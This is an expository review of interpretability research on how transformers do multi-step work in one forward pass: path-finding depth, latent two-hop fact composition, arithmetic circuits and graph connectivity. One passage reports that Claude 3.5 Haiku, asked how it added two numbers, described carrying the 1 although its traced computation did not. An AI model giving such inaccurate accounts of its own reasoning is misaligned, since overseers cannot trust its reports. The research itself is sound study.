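According to both formulas, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 permutations. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while going from 6 to 24 layers raises it to about 310. As the theory predicts, depth helps much more than width. But the formulas are based on only the best run for each size, so they may overestimate what a typical run achieves. The task also doesn't require choosing between branches, so a network that does well on it may not do well at path-finding.

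### Sharing layers with other tasks

All of these networks can devote every layer to one kind of problem, whereas a language model has to use the same layers for grammar, recalling facts and everything else. It also has to recognize that a prompt calls for chained lookups. If a six-layer network spent its first two layers on that, climbing one edge per layer would reach 3 edges instead of 5. Look-ahead by merging, the faster method, would lose more, dropping from 9 edges to 3.

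The network could avoid this loss by starting to climb immediately and suppressing the result later if the prompt requires something else. It could also run the climb alongside other computations in every layer and choose between their results at the end. Which of these happens determines whether to look for such circuits in the early or middle layers of large models.

It's also unclear how path-finding would get worse as other tasks compete for the same weights. The network might lose the ability to find the longest paths first and stay accurate on the rest. Or it might use the same vectors for several computations, making each lookup less reliable but leaving the maximum distance unchanged. Accuracy plotted against path length would drop sharply in the first case and decline gradually in the second.

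Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on only one task, so their experiments can't show whether learning other tasks reduces the number of steps that fit in one forward pass. Sanford and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of tasks requiring 0 to 16 lookups, and the deepest network handled all of them. But these tasks can share a circuit, so learning one hardly interferes with the others. A harder test would mix path-finding with ordinary text, because a model trained on both may finish one lookup too late to have enough layers left for the next.

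## Combining facts without writing the middle one down

A language model that answers a question by combining two facts also has to fit one lookup after another into a limited number of layers. Suppose it has to continue this text:

> The capital of the state containing Dallas is

The right answer, Austin, takes two facts, which form a short path through the model's memorized knowledge:

```
Dallas → Texas → Austin
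```

The first lookup finds the state that contains Dallas, and the second finds that state's capital. Each lookup is a *hop*, and Texas is the *bridge entity*, the unstated middle item that links the two facts. If the model continues directly with "Austin" without writing "Texas", both hops have to happen in one forward pass. This is called *latent multi-hop composition*.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model combined the facts, though. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model could produce Austin by association. It could also have memorized the answer to this question or guessed a well-known state capital.

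### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, answers this question. They trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then graphed how the features active on this prompt affect one another and grouped related features by hand.

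In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin".

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

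The most informative test swapped the bridge. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so neither an association between Dallas and Austin nor a memorized answer can explain this. The second lookup must have started from the state represented in the middle. (The swap changes one fact in a chain, which is a much smaller step than giving a system a new goal.)

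Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route on this prompt, so the swap doesn't show that the model normally relies on the two-step route alone. They say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that latent composition happens, but not how often.

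### Where the two lookups happen

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, had already studied such questions in six open models from 2023 and 2024. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt. The Dallas question, for example, would be removed if the model also answered "Austin" to "the capital of the state is" or "the capital of Dallas is".

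They focused on two positions, the last token of the source entity ("Dallas") and the last token of the prompt ("is"). To find out what a vector at one of these positions represented, they copied it into a separate prompt that gives short descriptions of several names, in place of the final name. If the model then described Texas, the vector contained the bridge entity in a form the model could use.

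The bridge was readable at the source entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable when the models answered correctly.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge at the source entity | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
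| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appears at the source entity before the answer appears at the last token. The researchers also found signs of information passing between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers. In one test, they blocked attention from the last token to the source entity for seven layers at a time and checked whether the model still gave the answer.

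They describe this as a sequential pathway, in which early layers find Texas, middle layers pass it on, and later layers find Austin. The table only partly supports this order. In three of the six models, at the last token, the answer becomes readable earlier on average than the bridge does. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they can't settle the order within a single question. The last token may also receive Texas in a form that this method can't read. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the hops line up with successive layers.

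### When the bridge comes too late

The sequential account may explain why a model that stores both facts can still fail to combine them. Suppose a hypothetical 32-layer model stores the capital of Texas in layers 8 to 14. If the prompt mentions Texas, the vector for Texas passes through those layers and picks up Austin. If the prompt mentions only Dallas and the model doesn't arrive at Texas until layer 16, the layers that store its capital have already run, and a forward pass can't return to them.

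Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*. They took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall each fact separately, copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the forward pass continue from there. If "Texas" appears only in a late layer, this sends it back through the earlier layers that store its capital. Depending on the model and position, back-patching produced the right answer in 32–66% of these cases.

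These percentages count a question as fixed if any combination of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 combinations, and picking the right one requires knowing the answer, so back-patching isn't a practical way to improve a model. It also gives the model more layers in which to finish its computation, so it can't distinguish a fact stored too early from a computation that ran out of layers.

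The timing of the bridge is also weak evidence. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge appeared at the source entity three layers later on failed questions than on successful ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

### Training a network to compose

A network trained from scratch on invented facts offers a cleaner test, because the researchers know exactly which facts it has seen and in which combinations. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024; not the *ALPINE* team) trained an eight-layer transformer on a random graph of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 facts of the form "the *r* of *h* is *b*", for a total of 40,000.

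They split the facts at random into a group of 95% and a group of 5%. The training data contained every single fact from both groups, plus a sample of the two-hop facts that follow from the larger group. In the main run there were 7.2 of these for every single fact in that group, or about 274,000. The researchers then tested two kinds of new combination:

- **In-distribution**: two facts from the larger group, whose combination was not in the training data.
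- **Out-of-distribution**: two facts from the smaller group, which the network had seen only as single facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on in-distribution tests had never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Such a jump, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called *grokking*. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

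### The circuit for composition

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by swapping activations between inputs and by converting vectors directly into token scores. The prompt is just three tokens, an entity and two relations. Applied to the Dallas question, the circuit would work like this:

| After layer | Position of "state" | Position of "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | state | capital |
| 5 | Texas | capital |
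| 8 | – | Austin |

The lower layers look up the first fact and put Texas at the position of the first relation. The second relation stays at its own position until the upper layers combine it with Texas and look up the second fact.

The first half of this circuit was present early, since the bridge was readable at layer 5 throughout grokking. But at the start, the bridge had very little effect on the answer. The network was probably still memorizing each combination of entity and relations as a separate item. The connection from the bridge to the answer became much stronger during grokking, as the upper layers learned the second lookup.

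The researchers explain the change by how much each method has to store. Memorizing requires storing all 40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations. The circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, one for each lookup, for a total of 80,000 items. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, favors the more compact solution. The network generalized sooner when the researchers increased weight decay or included more two-hop facts per single fact. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not have this effect.

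The second copy also explains the out-of-distribution failure. Training puts a fact into the upper layers only if some training example uses it for the second hop. Facts in the smaller group were never used this way, so the network stored them only in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that on the failed questions, the bridge and the second relation were both at their usual positions after layer 5. The first lookup had therefore worked, but the upper layers didn't contain the fact needed for the second.

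### Why comparison generalized

The same kind of network did generalize on another task that uses two facts. It learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to predict whether one entity was younger than, older than, or the same age as another. After grokking, it also correctly compared entities whose ages it had never used in a comparison during training.

Comparison, by contrast, needs no bridge, so the network can look up both ages at the same time, each at its own entity's position. It does this in the lower layers, and the upper layers only compare the results. Each fact therefore needs just one copy, and once the network learns a fact, it is stored where every later comparison can use it.

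If the missing second copy is what makes composition fail, giving both lookups access to the same storage should help. The researchers tested this by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, in effect running one block of four layers twice. The network then began to get the out-of-distribution combinations right, although this took much longer than the in-distribution ones. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the change does exactly what the explanation requires. (It also halves the number of separate layers, but it's hard to see how that alone would help.)

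In a harder version of the comparison task, the small network solved what looks like a search problem without searching. For some entities, the researchers withheld the attributes and included only comparisons with entities whose attributes were known. To compare two such entities, a solver has to find two others that link them, and each of those appears in more than 900 facts on average. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in early 2024, got the facts in their prompts and scored between 11% and 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The small network scored 99.3% after training on the facts. It had worked out most of the missing attributes during training, so at test time it only had to look up two values and compare them.

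### Ruling out association and guesswork

Results on real language models are harder to interpret, because nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might well give the correct answer, the United States, just because that country was often mentioned with her name in its training data. They therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. By this standard, the Dallas question would be a poor test without the swap.

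Another way to rule out association is to teach a model facts that don't exist anywhere else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 invented couples and birthplaces. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The researchers then tested the models on the two-hop question for the other 243 couples.

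The models could state the individual facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right answer, which was about the same as for answers shuffled at random between questions.

Wang and colleagues' account predicts this result, since the test used facts that had never been the second hop of a combination. But Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, then training the whole model on two-hop questions. Accuracy remained close to chance. They add that if facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be around 50%.

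So having the facts in the right order isn't enough. Perhaps the later layers had learned to respond to the vector that the written name "Hay" produces, and the model computes a different vector from "Russ's spouse". Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either.

Latent composition did work in two other situations. Models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, they could name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. A well-known fact such as who created Python has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as the second part of a longer statement. The upper layers may therefore already hold a usable copy of it, although the study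 didn't test this.

These results make it unsafe to generalize from either kind of experiment alone, because tests with real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine facts, and tests with newly taught facts can understate it.

### Each extra hop needs more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments on invented facts to three and four hops. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people with 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data contained every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions. The table gives the smallest sample they tried that let the model answer at least 80% of new questions correctly.

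| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. More hops require more questions mainly because each hop multiplies the number of ways to combine relations by 20. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well.

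Training the model on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop questions in stages, cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all the questions from the start didn't reduce the number. With staged training, the model learned the early lookups first and built the later ones on them.

In the four-hop model, the lookups happened in sequence across the layers. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly in layer 1, and changing the second mainly in layers 2 and 3. This order fits the theoretical results on depth and is clearer than what researchers have found in large models.

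Ordinary text contains far fewer explicit exercises of this kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, on a very simple two-hop question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and matched each of them with another person born in the same year. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. None of them reliably did better than guessing, although all the facts were in the prompt.

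### How many hops current models manage

Larger models do better than this. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with written reasoning turned off. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and scored each model only on chains where it knew every fact. In a second version, they gave the facts in the prompt among 16 decoy chains, with invented names for people and places. The table shows the results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

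| Hops | Facts from memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | At least 94% |
| 4 | At most 12% | 81% (Kimi) |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

Facts in the prompt are easier to combine than memorized facts, perhaps because attention can retrieve prompt facts at any layer, while memorized facts are available only in the layers that store them.

Accuracy from memory also falls faster as questions get longer than it would if mistakes only accumulated. A two-hop question has one join between facts and a four-hop question has three. If every join succeeded 64% of the time, as in the best two-hop result, the model would get about 26% of the four-hop questions right. It got at most 12% right. A model that runs out of layers would show such a drop, though the longer chains may also contain more obscure facts.

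In the same study, the models received random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes as lists of edges, much like the prompts of the small path-finding networks. The three large models could almost always name a neighbor of a given node, but they named a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding such a node is harder than following a chain of named relations, because the model also has to avoid nodes only one step away.

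Brauer and colleagues measured two-hop accuracy on a different kind of question, such as which letter ends the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. With meaningless filler before the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%.

The most relevant measurements of closed models come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. According to Brauer and colleagues, he found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 18% of three-hop questions without filler and 34% with 300 counting tokens as filler in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 also did better on multi-hop questions with filler. Newer models may do better.

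In the newer results, language models combine separately learned facts in a single forward pass on a large share of two-hop questions and some three-hop ones, which refutes the strong claim that they can't do this at all. But the best of the three open models in the main comparison still fails on more than a third of two-hop questions when it knows both facts, and all three fail on nearly all chains of four or more hops. The two-hop scores may also be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links non-neighboring entities, but they couldn't check whether the first entity and the answer had appeared together in the models' training text.

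## Arithmetic by many small rules

Subtracting 68 from 226 takes several steps the way children learn it. They work from right to left, borrowing from the next column when they need to, so each column depends on the one before. A language model that answers "158" without writing anything else has to get there in one forward pass. It might work through the columns layer by layer, or it might have memorized the answer.

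In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models from 2021 to 2024 (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) do arithmetic in a way that falls between memorizing answers and running a general algorithm. Each model has many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of certain answers. These contributions add up, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. The researchers call this a *bag of heuristics*.

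The study used the models without further training on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens (a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign), with numbers up to 300. The main results are for Llama3-8B, which correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions.

### From the operands to the last position

The model has to produce its answer to "226 − 68 =" at the equals sign, so information about both numbers and the minus sign has to reach that position first. To find out how it gets there, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, replacing the activations of individual attention heads and MLPs with those from randomly chosen prompts such as 21 + 17.

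Very few attention heads mattered, and three of them were important for all four operations. Each of the three copied from a single position. The head in layer 2 copied the operator, the one in layer 15 copied the second number, and the one in layer 16 copied the first. The first MLP had already added some useful information about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

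The MLPs at the last position do the rest of the computation. Linear probes could read the answer reliably only there, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. When the researchers replaced each component outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of these neurons mattered for only one of the four operations.

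### How overlapping rules pick out 158

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of numbers in that range. This rule alone leaves 31 candidates. The table adds two more rules for illustration and counts how many of the three rules each number fits.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 58 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
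| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 149 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron can follow such a rule without computing the full result. For example, the difference between two even numbers is even, and subtracting a number that ends in 68 from a larger one that ends in 26 gives a result that ends in 58.

None of the three rules is enough by itself, but only 158 satisfies all of them. Without the range rule, 158 would tie with nine other numbers that end in 58. Without the last-digits rule, it would tie with 15 other even numbers. The parity rule is redundant here because the other two rules already single out 158. In the real model, thousands of neurons contribute, with different strengths.

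Nikankin and colleagues identified five types of rule. Three respond to a property of one of the numbers or of the result: the range it falls in, its remainder (such as 2 after division by 5) or a pattern in its digits. A fourth responds when both numbers are the same, which in subtraction means the answer is 0. The fifth occurs only in division and promotes a small set of unrelated results.

A rule about only one of the two numbers can't determine the answer. The neurons that implement such rules often pass information to later layers instead of directly making the correct tokens more likely, so the collection of rules has some structure.

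The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the prompts the rule covers overlapped by at least 60% with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. A "range neuron" may therefore also respond to quite a few sums outside its range. The researchers defined the types of rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

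### Removing the rules

Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these neurons. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, such as those for an even first number, and compared accuracy on 100 prompts covered by that type's rule with accuracy on 100 that weren't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the covered prompts and by less on the others.

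The model still got most of the covered prompts right, partly because other rules also favored the right answer. Most rules in the arithmetic circuit work side by side, so losing one usually only makes the answer less certain. In path-finding, by contrast, if a head in the tree network fails to find the edge E→F, the climb from G can't continue to D.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed neurons from all the rules that applied to each prompt. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model can therefore do without any one rule, but not without all the rules that cover a sum.

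Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, which allowed Nikankin and colleagues to check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest they found to be good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of rules formed gradually. In each checkpoint, neurons that kept their role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what the rules contributed, and removing the relevant neurons always caused a large drop in accuracy.

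So Pythia didn't switch late to a new circuit, unlike the network that Wang, Yue and colleagues saw do so when it learned to compose facts. But Pythia is a weak example, because even its final version answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, and the removal test used only prompts that it got right. A model that learns arithmetic well might develop differently.

### Why some answers are wrong

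A model might get a sum wrong because too few of its rules cover it, or because the rules that cover it contribute too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more neurons on average whose rules covered the sum, but those neurons together boosted the right answer slightly less. This can happen if a neuron doesn't respond to every sum its rule covers, or if it barely raises the right number's score.

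This is weak evidence, because the difference is slight and there were only 100 prompts. The total boost for the right answer also can't explain an error by itself, because the outcome depends on the competing answers. In the table, 158 would lose to 168 if the range neuron raised 168 far more than 158.

### Numbers as waves

Other researchers have found more regular structure in how models add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums of numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of new sums right.

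For 15 + 93, they measured how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer. Plotted along the number line, these scores often formed waves. One MLP raised all the even numbers, for example, and another layer favored every tenth number. In an idealized form, each wave has its peak at the right answer, 108:

> contribution to the score of *n* = height × cos(2π(*n* − 108) / period)

A wave with period 2 peaks at every even number, one with period 5 peaks at 103, 108 and 113, and one with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. These short waves determine the last digit but can't distinguish 108 from 98. To do that, the model needs long waves, which favor numbers of about the right size. In this example, the five strongest waves were enough to give the right answer.

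The researchers tested whether the model relied on these waves by filtering the long or short ones out of its attention layers, its MLPs or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs thus mainly supply the answer's rough size, and attention mainly supplies its exact last digit. The mistakes fit this division. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

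The short waves come from pretraining on ordinary text, which gives the vectors for number tokens the same periods. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums from scratch, it didn't develop these waves. It got 94.4% of the sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch got 54% right, but it got 100% right when it started with number vectors from a pretrained model.

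### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe how such periodic vectors could produce a sum. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the vector for a number *a* largely fits this form:

> *a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

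The first part grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with *T* hours. The researchers call the whole shape a helix because it combines a line with circles.

Adding two numbers then means adding their positions on each clock. On the ten-hour clock, 15 is at 5 and 93 is at 3, so their sum is at 8. The sum is also at 8 on the hundred-hour clock, so only the part that grows steadily can show that it is 108 rather than 8.

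GPT-J adds two numbers in three main stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. Copying the real vector for the first number into a run with a different first number raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. The fitted nine-component helix raised it by up to 7.21, and a standard summary of the same size by up to 6.13. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect, so the good fit isn't just due to a flexible formula.

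The middle stage is less certain. The MLPs could use the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* to combine the numbers, but the researchers couldn't find this computation in the model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was too low by 10 in 46% of cases and too high by 10 in 28%. The low answers did not occur mostly when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they should have if the model was failing to carry. The researchers therefore place the error in the last stage, where numbers ten apart get similar scores. The waves that Zhou and colleagues found would cause the same confusion.

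### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

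The estimate can be rough, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. For example, if the estimate placed the sum between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95. Neither path has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

However, when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them. Anthropic's method for tracing computations captures only part of what happens on any prompt, so the model may use other paths as well.

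### One mechanism or several?

These accounts agree on a good deal:

| Account | Rough size | Exact ending |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Rules about ranges | Rules about remainders and digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Long waves | Short waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The steadily growing part and the clock with 100 hours | The clocks with 2, 5 and 10 hours |
| Anthropic | The estimating path | The last-digit path |

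The helix and the rules partly describe the same mechanism at different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that reads the helix's period-5 component will respond to every fifth number, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

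Nikankin and colleagues consider the Fourier account incomplete because many of the rules they found aren't periodic. There is also disagreement about whether the model represents the sum before it scores possible answers. The clock account requires this, but a bag of heuristics can favor the right answer without representing the sum as a whole.

The detailed evidence for the clock comes from GPT-J, while the main evidence for the rules comes from Llama3-8B. In the closely related Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified algorithm. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. So the clock may describe how GPT-J adds small numbers well, but not how Llama adds larger ones. Removing the helix for the sum from a Llama model and checking which rule neurons still respond would help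 settle this.

The accounts also differ on which parts of the network compute the answer. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention supplied most of the exact ending. In the other two studies, attention mainly copied the numbers, and MLPs did most of the calculation.

### When a carry travels more than one column

The models discussed so far could write each answer as a single token. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, open models from 2023 and 2024, write one digit at a time from left to right. For 147 + 255 = 402, they have to write the 4 first. The hundreds add up to only 3, so the model has to account for a carry that starts in the units (7 + 5 = 12) and passes through the tens (4 + 5 + 1 = 10).

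Here each step really does depend on another:

> carry into a column = ⌊(sum of the digits in the column to its right + carry into that column) / 10⌋

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that these models predict a carry from only the next column to the right. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there can't be a carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there must be one. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, which the models don't use, so the prediction is a guess.

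The researchers tested this with five sets of 100 sums. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the tens digits added up to 9, and did well otherwise. They struggled even when nothing needed to be carried, as in 256 + 142. While the models were writing the first digit, linear probes could identify the last digit less than 24% of the time.

With random digits, this rule should get the first digit right 95% of the time. It requires a guess only when the two digits sum to 9, which happens in 10 of 100 pairs, and about half of those guesses should be right. Baeumel and colleagues calculate 97.4%, which is close to the models' actual accuracy of 95–98%, but their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Most of the measured scores are above 95%, which suggests that the models get at least some information from the units.

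The rule does worse as more numbers are added, because the carry can be larger than 1. With four numbers it can be as high as 3, so a tens-column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the next digit uncertain. With random digits, this happens 30% of the time. The accuracy of both models, and of Llama-3-8B, fell sharply as the sums grew from two numbers to eleven.

A network could work out carries without following them one column at a time. When two numbers are added, each column either produces a carry, passes one on or stops it, and two neighboring columns can be combined into a block that does one of the same three things. Combining neighboring blocks at each layer would double their length each time, much like path merging. The results for Mistral and Gemma suggest that these models hadn't learned to do this reliably.

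### Multiplying longer numbers

Multiplication is even harder, because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands column adds four of the 16 single-digit products and a carry that depends on six more. Together, these 10 products involve every digit of both numbers.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes transformers' usual failure to learn multiplication to how they are trained. Transformers trained in the standard way, by predicting the next token, didn't learn which distant digits to combine. A model trained with *implicit chain of thought*, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them, did learn this, so a transformer can represent the necessary connections.

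*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance between the digits comes from writing the problem as a single line of text. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, every step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. But the grid already shows which products belong together. A language model that reads the problem as text has to learn this grouping, which standard training failed to teach.

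## How training data favors a general procedure or a shortcut

Training changes a network's weights only as long as the network makes mistakes on its training examples. If a shortcut gets nearly all of those examples right, there is little left to correct, even if the same network could represent a general method. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore learn different solutions when their training examples expose different mistakes. (Their random starting weights matter too, as the varying success of identical training runs has shown.)

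### A network that fails on two chains

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine whether two nodes are connected by a path of up to 3<sup>*L*</sup> edges. They also studied when training finds this method. They trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of sharing an edge. The network had to predict whether a path connected each pair. On new graphs of the same kind, it almost always got every pair right.

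They then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of 10 nodes each, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of 10 nodes each (in a clique, every node has an edge to every other). Accuracy fell to nearly zero on both, even though two layers can handle paths of up to nine edges. The longest path in these chains has nine edges, and nodes in the same clique are one edge apart. Changing the training settings or adding layers didn't help.

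A graph counts as correct only if the network gets all 190 pairs right, so the network may have been right about most pairs even in the graphs it failed. But a network that had learned the exact method would have made no mistakes on these graphs.

### Multiplying matrices or counting neighbors

Ye and colleagues explain the failure with the simplified transformer from their proof. Each position starts with a row of numbers that identifies its node and marks the node's neighbors. Attention compares two such rows using a matrix of weights. The weight for nodes *p* and *q* determines how much the attention score changes when one row marks *p* and the other marks *q*.

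Because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, renumbering them shouldn't change the answer. The researchers prove that if every layer respects this, each block of weights contains only two different values, one for *p* = *q* and one for all other cases. When attention compares the neighbors of nodes *i* and *j*, the score is then:

> score(*i*, *j*) = *a* × (number of neighbors they share) + *b* × (degree of *i*) × (degree of *j*)

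The degree of a node is the number of its neighbors, and each node counts as its own neighbor here.

The part with *a* belongs to what the researchers call the *algorithmic channel*. Two nodes share a neighbor only if they are at most two edges apart, so this part never links nodes in separate pieces of the graph. Over several layers, it covers longer distances by multiplying adjacency matrices. The part with *b* belongs to the *heuristic channel*, which counts neighbors but ignores which nodes they are.

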